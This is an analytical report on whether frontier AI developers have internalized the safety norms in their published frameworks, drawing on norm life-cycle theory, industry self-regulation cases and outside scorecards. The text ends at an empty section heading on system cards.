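# Indicators of internalized safety norms at frontier AI developers

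## What an internalized norm is and what a frontier safety framework asks for

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what it will do if it finds them. These are capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in some places have since made parts of them compulsory.

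A company may keep a safety promise because it fears a fine or a scandal, or because its staff test models before release without questioning whether they should, much as a surgeon scrubs before an operation. Political scientists call the second case internalization. Their account of how norms become internalized comes mostly from the study of states, so applying it to companies requires some care.

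### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The identity can be "state", "doctor" or, in this report, "frontier AI developer". A norm differs from a regularity in behaviour because it carries a sense of ought. People disapprove of those who break it, and those who break it tend to explain themselves. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept giving reasons why it needed land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that it would have had nothing to justify without an emerging norm against mines. They therefore keep the existence of a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, since a government's excuses for breaking a norm can show that the norm exists.

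Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's influence into three stages. The first, emergence, is driven by "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views on proper conduct who try to persuade others. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such people's motives to empathy, altruism and belief in the idea itself, rather than to self-interest, which explains them poorly. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from, and eventually they need governments to take up the cause.

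If enough governments adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted it, and that some states matter more than others. For example, support for a land mine ban from Britain and France, which produced mines, probably had a much greater effect than support from a country that neither made nor used them.

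In the cascade that follows the tipping point, states that already hold the norm, together with international organizations and campaign networks, press the remaining states to adopt it through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. In the theory, this process is called socialization. Governments adopt the norm because they want to look legitimate and to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Many do so without pressure from their own citizens.

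Internalization is the third stage. Actors accept the norm so widely that following it becomes "almost automatic", and they no longer debate whether to. Few people now argue about whether women should vote, for example. This lack of debate also makes an internalized norm "hard to discern", in Finnemore and Sikkink's words. The journal that carried their article had published one piece on women or gender in its first fifty years, and they suspected a norm that such research was not a proper topic. Such a norm could operate without an editor ever rejecting a manuscript on those grounds, because it would not occur to researchers to submit one.

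People internalize norms largely through professional training and habit. Medical school teaches technique, but it also teaches doctors to value life above other things, and they carry that value into whatever organization hires them. People who go through the same procedure together many times come to rely on it, and Finnemore and Sikkink think that changing a procedure can gradually shift convictions without anyone intending it. Institutionalization, which means writing a norm into laws, codes, organizations and procedures, supplies the procedures that people repeat. It usually starts well before internalization, and Finnemore and Sikkink discuss it mainly as a step towards the cascade, because a written rule makes clear what counts as a violation. A norm can be law for years while people obey it only for fear of the penalty, so institutionalization alone is weak evidence of internalization.

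The age of a norm is a poor guide to its stage, because norms spread at very different speeds. Finnemore and Sikkink date the campaign for women's suffrage from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and by the figures they cite, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote. Until then, no country had done so without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Over the next twenty years about forty-eight more countries followed, several of them without such pressure. Support for a ban on land mines grew much faster. About 60 states backed it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

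Finnemore and Sikkink say that it is not inevitable for a norm to complete its life cycle, and that many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed despite a powerful international campaign run by many of the same people who won the vote for women.

### What a framework contains

*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts the contents of a good framework into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. The core of such a framework is what the analyst Holden Karnofsky called an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Developers can agree to this promise without agreeing on how soon, if ever, a model will have the capability.

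OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a clear example of an if-then rule for biological and chemical weapons. If a model reaches a capability threshold called High, OpenAI must apply security controls while the model is still in development and, before release, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches High when it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to be "counterfactual", which means OpenAI compares it with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

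A second, higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could, when connected to laboratory equipment, produce a biological agent without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Much depends on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' documents and found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

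Tests often leave open whether a model has crossed a framework's threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year. In a clearer case, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

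### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and METR published a more general proposal later that month. Meanwhile, the British government was urging developers to publish their safety policies before the AI safety summit it hosted that November. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its framework on 18 December.

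The largest step came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the following summit, in France in early 2025. The deadline seems to have had some effect. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and noted that more than half had announced theirs that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other eight signatories had not kept the promise. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these included the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

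Companies have kept revising their published safety policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had also begun a revision.

The early part of this history fits the life cycle well. METR and Anthropic look like norm entrepreneurs, and the summits gave them a platform. In the British government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), an Amazon executive used the language of norms, describing the commitments as the culmination of "a multi-year effort to establish global norms".

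Applying the one-third rule here would be a mistake, or at least premature, even though well over a third of the signatories (twelve of twenty) have published frameworks. Finnemore and Sikkink took the fraction from studies of states and offered it as a hypothesis. The twenty companies had also already promised to publish, so they are a favorable sample, and the count leaves out developers who never signed, such as China's DeepSeek.

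### Four acts

Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating a collection of norms as a single norm. Their example is sovereignty, a set of rules whose mix has changed over time. A frontier safety framework is also a collection of norms, and it helps to separate four acts: publishing a framework, testing a model before release, disclosing results and incidents, and holding a model back when safeguards fall short. The Seoul signatories made some commitment on each. Readers can use METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) to check how far the twelve frameworks adopted the commitments on testing and on holding models back.

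Publishing is the cheapest of them. A company does most of the work once, and anyone can see whether it has been done.

Testing takes more resources, and its quality is harder for outsiders to judge. The Seoul signatories committed to assessing risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often to test. Only seven contain a commitment to full elicitation, trying hard to draw out everything a model can do so that a poor result isn't due to inadequate testing.

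The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Developers usually report results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its safety tests and safeguards. The Seoul text has no clause on reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 later introduced that duty.

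A developer that holds back can lose its place in the market. At Seoul, the companies committed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both. Those counts date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safety measures are inadequate.

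Anthropic kept publishing new versions of its policy after it gave up the pledge, which shows why the acts need separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not publish the evaluations. A developer like that might have internalized a norm of testing but not one of disclosure, or it might be testing for reasons unrelated to any norm.

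### Employees, firms and the industry

Employees, firms and whole industries can all internalize a norm, though "internalize" means something slightly different for each. For an employee, an internalized norm is close to a professional conscience. An engineer who has one would feel uneasy about releasing an untested model wherever she worked. In a firm, the norm is part of the routine. The release schedule includes time for testing, nobody has to argue for that time, and the practice continues after the people who introduced it leave. In an industry that has internalized the norm, a newcomer writes a safety framework because that is part of becoming a frontier developer, and its competitors would find it strange if it did not.

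A norm can be internalized at one of these levels but not at another. Researchers may take testing for granted while the executives above them consider before every launch whether it is worth doing, and a firm that has fully absorbed the norm may still compete with others that have not. Finnemore and Sikkink are cautious about inferring from one level to another. Much of what they say about esteem and conformity rests on experiments with individuals, and they admit that it is difficult to apply such findings to states. The same difficulty applies to companies, though perhaps a little less where one founder makes the large decisions, because his wish to be thought well of can then influence the whole firm. A researcher's resignation over a skipped test is good evidence of her own convictions but much weaker evidence of what her former employer takes for granted.

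## How to tell an internalized norm from calculated compliance

Suppose two AI developers test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. Staff at one would not consider skipping the tests. Managers at the other have calculated that the tests take a few weeks, that a scandal would cost more than the delay, and that large customers ask about testing. As long as that calculation favors testing, an outsider sees both companies run tests, publish a system card and release the model. The difference shows only when that calculation changes, for instance when a rival is about to launch and the tests are behind schedule.

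The managers who made this calculation are practising calculated compliance, which means following a norm because it benefits the company, and only as long as it does. This isn't fraudulent, and such a company may test carefully for years. But predicting what it will do under pressure requires knowing its reasons for following the norm, which a system card doesn't contain.

A lack of debate is also ambiguous evidence of an internalized norm. The journal that carried Finnemore and Sikkink's article had published almost nothing on women. An internalized norm may explain this, but perhaps few scholars cared about the subject, or those who did sent their work elsewhere. Similarly, if no executive at an AI company has ever proposed releasing an untested model, the idea may be unthinkable there, or nobody may yet have had a good enough reason to propose it.

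Finnemore and Sikkink accept that evidence of a norm can only be indirect, but point out that the same is true of interests and threats. They also observe that people earn praise for following a norm, unless it is so internalized that following it provokes no reaction. Surgeons, for example, aren't praised for scrubbing. So if journalists and policymakers praise a developer for testing its model, they probably do not yet take testing for granted.

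### Three ways of measuring a norm

Political scientists have not agreed on how to measure the strength of a norm. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that assessments vary widely depending on the concepts used and have often led to competing conclusions. Three approaches are useful for safety frameworks, and a researcher would count different things under each.

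Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define a norm's strength as the extent of the collective expectations attached to a principled idea. They propose two indicators of strength, institutionalization and concordance (how widely actors affirm the idea). They apply these indicators to two norms about how countries should deal with past atrocities. Legal accountability emerged in the early 1990s and is strong today, while truth-seeking appeared later and remains weak.

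Applied to AI, this approach would count the developers that publicly endorse each commitment and the laws, codes and company procedures that contain it. The counting is fairly easy, but it doesn't show whether a developer has internalized the commitment, which matters most here. Every company in an industry could expect the others to publish a framework, and say so, yet publish its own only because the others would notice if it didn't.

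*Norms under Challenge* (Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2019) offers a broader scheme, with four dimensions of a norm's robustness. Besides concordance, it considers third-party reactions (what others do when someone breaks the norm), compliance (whether behaviour matches it) and implementation (whether actors have built it into law and institutions). A researcher studying frontier AI would therefore look at what developers endorse, whether rivals and governments object when a company skips a test, how often companies skip tests, and who has the authority to stop a launch.

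Zimmermann and Deitelhoff also distinguish two kinds of dispute. In application contestation, people argue about whether an accepted norm covers a particular case or what it requires there. In validity contestation, they argue about whether the norm should bind anyone at all. A developer that says a small update to an old model does not need a full round of tests is contesting how the testing norm applies. A developer that says no company should hold back a model while its competitors carry on is contesting the validity of the norm of holding back.

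*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) concludes that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims. Norms stay robust when the dispute is about how to apply them, provided that it does not become permanent. The evidence is six case studies: the torture ban, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the duty to prosecute international crimes, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, and the older disputes over privateering and the slave trade. Six cases are not many, and the causes differed. In the four contemporary cases, challengers moved on to attacking the norm itself because they saw the procedures of international institutions as unfair. In the two historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

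*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) argues that vague norms provoke more disputes about application than precise ones, and that norms requiring action provoke more than norms prohibiting it. Frontier safety frameworks are full of vague duties to act, such as testing models thoroughly and reducing risk sufficiently. One should therefore expect frequent disputes over what counts as a thorough test, even from developers who sincerely accept the duty to test.

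In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2020) defines internalization without assuming that actors comply almost automatically. She considers a norm internalized when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation among the people it concerns. Disputes about the norm continue after that. She thinks disputes about how to apply a norm help it become internalized, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink stress habit and institutionalization. She also adds a fourth stage to the norm life cycle, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another.

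Her version suits a young industry better, since nobody could expect AI developers to stop arguing about tests they are still inventing. But if internalization no longer implies compliance, a company could count as having internalized the testing norm while regularly failing to test. That makes her version less useful to most people who ask whether developers have internalized their safety rules, because they want to know what the developers will do.

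### The dispute over the torture ban

The torture ban shows that whether a norm appears internalized can depend heavily on the measure used. After 11 September 2001, the United States secretly tortured suspected terrorists. Government lawyers wrote memos in 2002 and 2003 arguing that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, narrowing the definition of torture, and claiming that the president could override the law. Meanwhile, officials kept publicly denying that the United States tortured anyone.

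*Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) calls this covert validity contestation. The American lawyers were ostensibly arguing about how the ban on torture applies, including what counts as torture and whom the treaties protect. But the ban allows no exceptions, so an argument for exceptions attacks the ban itself. A developer could similarly undermine its own framework without criticizing it. It could keep the promise to hold back any model that crosses a capability threshold, but define the threshold so narrowly that no model ever crosses it.

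Schmidt and Sikkink checked the ban on torture against all four of Zimmermann and Deitelhoff's dimensions. Concordance held up. Just over 120 countries had ratified the UN convention against torture by 2000 and 162 had by 2017, and none withdrew. Ten of the newcomers opted out of supervision by the convention's committee, a higher share than before. But twenty-six countries formally objected after 2000 to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty, and there had been few such objections before then.

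To study how other governments reacted, Schmidt and Sikkink used leaked American diplomatic cables, which record what officials said in private. European governments complained, at first separately and to little effect. The Dutch government delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years because it worried about the political consequences if prisoners taken by Dutch soldiers ended up at Guantánamo Bay. Sudan and others cited American practice to excuse their own. Yet even governments that tortured people condemned the United States for doing so, and none said the ban no longer applied.

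Compliance with the norm against torture was mixed. Average reported torture worldwide had been roughly flat since 2000. But in the forty countries that had actively helped the CIA's programme, torture increased relative to countries that had not taken part, although the two groups had looked similar beforehand. Countries still continued to implement the norm, and the number with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 2 in 1999 to 117 in 2017.

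A researcher who counted only concordance and institutionalization would probably call the ban strong, and perhaps growing stronger. Using different evidence, the political scientist Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the ban was suffering a crisis of legitimacy inside the United States, which could spread to the international norm. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a post on a blog about world politics, replied that he relied too heavily on the American public's apathy and should have looked at reactions abroad. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, find that the American challenge did not spread. They partly credit the UN's Committee against Torture, which left room for disagreement. Where institutions were more hierarchical and unresponsive to criticism, as in the dispute between African states and the International Criminal Court, opposition hardened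 and spread.

The ban on torture has clearly not become internalized worldwide by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, which requires almost automatic compliance. Schmidt and Sikkink cite Amnesty International's report that 141 countries practised torture in 2014. The ban could still count as internalized under García Iommi's definition, because widespread violation does not by itself rule that out. Much of this disagreement is about what "internalized" should mean, and new facts would not resolve it.

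Schmidt and Sikkink found that governments that resisted American policy often did so because they feared that their own officials would end up in court or in political trouble. An Irish official, for example, warned in 2004 that Ireland itself might be in breach of the torture conventions if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. The torture ban was most resilient where officials expected someone to enforce it. A norm can therefore be robust because people fear the consequences of breaking it. A high score on all four dimensions would not show whether AI developers had internalized their safety norms or had only learned that breaking them had serious consequences.

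### When the policy and the work come apart

The main rival explanation for the spread of frameworks is decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy without changing its daily practice. In calculated compliance, the organization does follow the policy. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, funders, professional bodies and others around them regard those structures as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work.

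A company's formal structure sometimes interferes with its work, and the company can protect both by keeping them separate. It writes its goals in vague terms, leaves the details to specialists whom everyone assumes to be acting in good faith, and avoids close inspection, which might reveal the gap between the structure and the work. This doesn't require cynicism, because the people who write the policy may fully believe in it but have no influence over the launch schedule.

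Decoupling is a serious rival explanation because it predicts much of the evidence that people cite for a norm. Safety frameworks have spread quickly and resemble each other, as they would if developers had come to share an idea of proper conduct. Meyer and Rowan's argument predicts the same pattern, since companies seeking legitimacy will copy whatever document their critics already accept. Vague wording fits decoupling too, but the wording could simply be vague because the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities is immature.

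The two accounts predict different things about the work itself. If a framework shapes practice, it should affect things that nobody would change for show, such as the hours set aside for testing or a release date that moved because of a test result. A developer whose policy is decoupled from its practice should also be less willing to let outsiders watch the tests than to let them read the policy.

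### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have made similar promises, and two cases are old enough to show what became of them. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice on safety and pollution that member companies had to commit to. But in the early years members reported on their own progress, no independent body verified it, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

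In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so they could follow several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996, including plants owned by companies outside the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. This let them examine which companies joined and whether members cut emissions faster than non-members.

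The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average for their sectors. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up the improvement, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. The study is limited because toxic releases are only part of what Responsible Care covered, and the programme may have influenced companies that never joined. But a researcher who had counted signatures and codes in the mid-1990s would have reported a thriving norm. This is a reason to give a signed commitment very little weight when nobody checks on it and nothing happens to those who ignore it.

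The operators of American nuclear power plants set up a much stricter system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants to inspect each plant, and then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of the other operators learn them, so a chief executive with a poor rating has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs the operator money.

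Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. Rees generally credits INPO with making the plants safer, but the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. He also describes how peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO complained for years and the owner did little. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left.

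INPO shows that self-regulation can change what people do at work, which Responsible Care apparently did not. It is much weaker evidence of internalization. An operator facing inspections, higher premiums and the possible ruin of its industry has strong reasons to run a safe plant even if its managers have no convictions about safety. INPO also accredits training programmes for plant staff, and Finnemore and Sikkink think such training is one way people internalize norms. After decades of it, many operators may well follow the rules out of habit, but this is hard to confirm because the sanctions have always remained in place.

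### What each sign is worth

A sign distinguishes an internalized norm from calculated compliance only if a company complying only out of calculation would have behaved differently. Nobody has measured how well the signs below do this for AI developers, so the last column is a judgement based on the reasoning and cases above.

| Sign | If the norm were internalized | Under calculated compliance | How well it separates them |
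|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a framework that the law requires | It publishes | It publishes | Hardly at all |
| Frameworks resemble each other | Developers share an idea of proper conduct | Developers copy what satisfies critics | Poorly, and decoupling predicts it too |
| Conduct goes beyond the legal minimum | The developer keeps old practices that the law left out | It drops them unless they pay | Fairly well |
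| Launch schedules include time for testing | The time survives when a launch is late | The time shrinks when a launch is late | Well, if outsiders can see the schedule |
| Safety staff change jobs | They bring the practice with them, and it also continues where they left | It stops when its champions leave | Fairly well |
| Customers, investors and insurers ask about safety | The developer behaves the same whether they ask or not | It does what they reward | Poorly while they keep asking |
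| A rival skips a test | Other developers object, even at some cost to themselves | They keep quiet or follow suit | Fairly well, though criticizing a rival can also pay |
| The developer breaks its own rule | It admits the breach and repairs the procedure | It redefines the rule so that no breach occurred | Moderately, since an apology can also be good business |
| Outsiders ask to inspect the tests | The developer lets them in and accepts unwelcome findings | It lets them in if refusal would cost more | Well against decoupling, less well against calculation |
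| The developer revises its framework | It changes how it measures risk | It drops duties as they begin to bind | Fairly well, if the timing is clear |
| A model is not ready and nobody outside is demanding a delay | The developer holds it back | It releases the model | Best of all |

Compliance with a law is weak evidence of an internalized norm, even setting aside the penalties for breaking it, because the law may not reflect a norm in the wider society. In Duck of Minerva's *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, the political scientist Michelle Jurkovich asks whether every human right in law has a norm behind it. She also asks why it is so hard to shame anyone over hunger when everybody agrees it is repugnant.

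Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the comparison between signs more exact. Let H be the claim that a certain developer has internalized the norm of holding back an unsafe model, and let E be something the developer does. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that a developer has internalized the norm. The developer then publishes a framework that the law requires. Nearly every company would do this, so the observer puts the probability of publication at 0.98 if the norm is internalized and 0.95 if it is not. The probability that the norm is internalized becomes 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.76), or about 20.5%, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the publication.

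Suppose instead that the developer pauses a profitable launch although nobody outside has demanded it. The observer thinks a company that holds the norm would do this with probability 0.6, because even a sincere company may misjudge a risk or lose its nerve. The observer puts the probability at 0.1 for a company that does not hold the norm. Among a hundred developers like this one, twenty would hold the norm, and twelve of those would pause. Eight of the other eighty would also pause. Twelve of the twenty developers that pause would therefore hold the norm, so the observer's estimate rises from 20% to 60%.

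The estimate depends on the condition that nobody outside has demanded the pause. If a regulator was about to step in, or the model was too unreliable to sell, a calculating company might well have paused too. Raising that company's probability of pausing from 0.1 to 0.3 brings the estimate to only about 33%. If a hard case arises and the developer does not pause, the original figures bring the estimate down to 10%. An observer who counts only the pauses, and not the launches that should have been delayed, will therefore be too optimistic.

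An observer can multiply the effects of several signs together only if the signs are independent once one knows whether the norm is internalized, and often they are not. Suppose the developer that paused also publishes a statement explaining why. If every company that pauses publishes such a statement, it adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 60%. An observer who treated the statement as a separate sign, as strong as the pause, would wrongly raise the estimate to 90%. A framework, a signed pledge and a mention of both in a system card may overlap in the same way, since all of these may come from one decision by the same policy team.

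### Are AI developers too few and too changeable?

Finnemore and Sikkink built their theory for states, so it may not apply to AI companies. A state usually survives keeping a promise that hurts its interests, but an AI company that delays its models may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. The nuclear operators are a weak counterexample because most of them sold electricity in territories where they faced little competition. Only about a dozen companies have frameworks, which is too few for statistical tests like those King and Lenox ran.

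This objection is right that competition makes internalization less likely, which is a reason to start from a low probability. But competition doesn't make internalization impossible to detect, and it even helps a little, because it creates hard cases in which conviction and calculation lead to different decisions. Researchers have also applied the theory beyond states. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* looks for norms of international criminal law in the words and actions of rebel groups, non-governmental organizations and ordinary publics as well as governments. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves draw on legal scholars who study norms within a single country, including the decline of duelling among gentlemen in the American South. The small number of developers rules out some methods, but it also makes it feasible to follow each company closely and ask why it made a particular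 decision.

The other objection is that people form habits by repeating the same act, and AI developers keep changing their written rules. If a threshold changes twice a year, staff hardly have time to make a habit of applying it.

A developer that revises the details of a safety norm may still have internalized it, because the habit need not attach to the details. Surgeons in many hospitals have switched from long scrubbing with brushes to alcohol rubs without reconsidering whether to clean their hands. Similarly, a developer might replace every one of its tests and still never consider launching without testing. It matters which part of the rule a revision changes. When a company adopts a better test for biological risk, it revises how the norm applies. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause was a different sort of revision, because it changed when the company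 considers itself bound to hold back at all.

Still, constantly revising the details could weaken a norm in the long run. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann warn that a norm erodes when constant disputes keep its meaning from settling, because people can then no longer recognize a violation. If a framework changes before each major launch, staff may have no settled rule to internalize, and an outsider who suspects a breach will first have to determine which version was in force.

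## What the published frameworks and outside scoring show

By December 2025, the twelve companies with safety frameworks largely agreed on what such a document should cover. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the document. Eleven promised to protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. All but three (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) set capability thresholds. By METR's count, eleven documents covered biological or chemical weapons, but only six covered AI that automates AI research.

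Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon would count this as concordance, at least among companies that publish frameworks. But METR recorded only whether an element appeared in a document, and it counted stated intentions, so a company that had copied a paragraph about oversight would look the same as one that had thought hard about it.

### What the texts commit a company to

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, used a stricter method in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

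Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. To see what was already achievable in AI, the researchers combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 17% against 39%. Immature science is a reasonable excuse for frameworks being vague about how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. But other industries worked out long ago how to run internal audits and put an executive in charge of risk, so immature science doesn't explain why seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, or why the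 median score for having such an executive was also zero.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm they are willing to accept. Without knowing a company's tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are strong enough, and it is hard for anyone to notice if the company later accepts more risk. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and a company can keep a promise to consider a pause just by discussing one. Other frameworks commit companies to developing safeguards later without specifying them, so there is nothing to check until the dangerous model exists.

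SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that they scored documents, which may not reflect practice. A company could test its models carefully and write little about it, so the scores are poor evidence of what staff do every day. They are better evidence about expectations, and they suggest that the companies share an outline of a framework but agree much less on what it requires of them.

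### Scoring conduct

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing of models and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to score what companies did, and not just what they wrote. It used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

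The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Secrecy may explain some of this, because companies have good reasons not to publish their security measures. Still, nearly every framework now includes a commitment to protect model weights, and the study found very little that an outsider could use to confirm that protection.

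The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains against absolute standards, choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

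The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the July grades in the three domains most closely related to publishing, testing and disclosing.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ | B- |
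| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The grades vary more than they would if the whole industry had internalized these norms. Three companies have middling grades, Meta ranks below them, and the five below Meta do little of what the reviewers look for. The Future of Life Institute notes that the failing companies come from three regions, since xAI is American, DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. The reviewers were still asking Mistral for the framework it had promised at Seoul more than two years earlier. Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions, while four companies' grades fell. However, the editions were only six months apart, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents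 and military use.

The institute is also not a neutral judge, since one of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organized. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, so reviewers had less information about the companies with low grades. Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify. This objection has some merit for safeguards that only work while a model stays on the company's own servers, but much less for publishing a framework or testing a model before release.

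Some of the reviewers' recommendations are better evidence of habit than the grades are. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release. In a company where testing is routine, a bad result would stop a launch without anyone having to persuade the chief executive, but as far as outsiders can tell, someone at these three companies might still have to do so.

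### System cards

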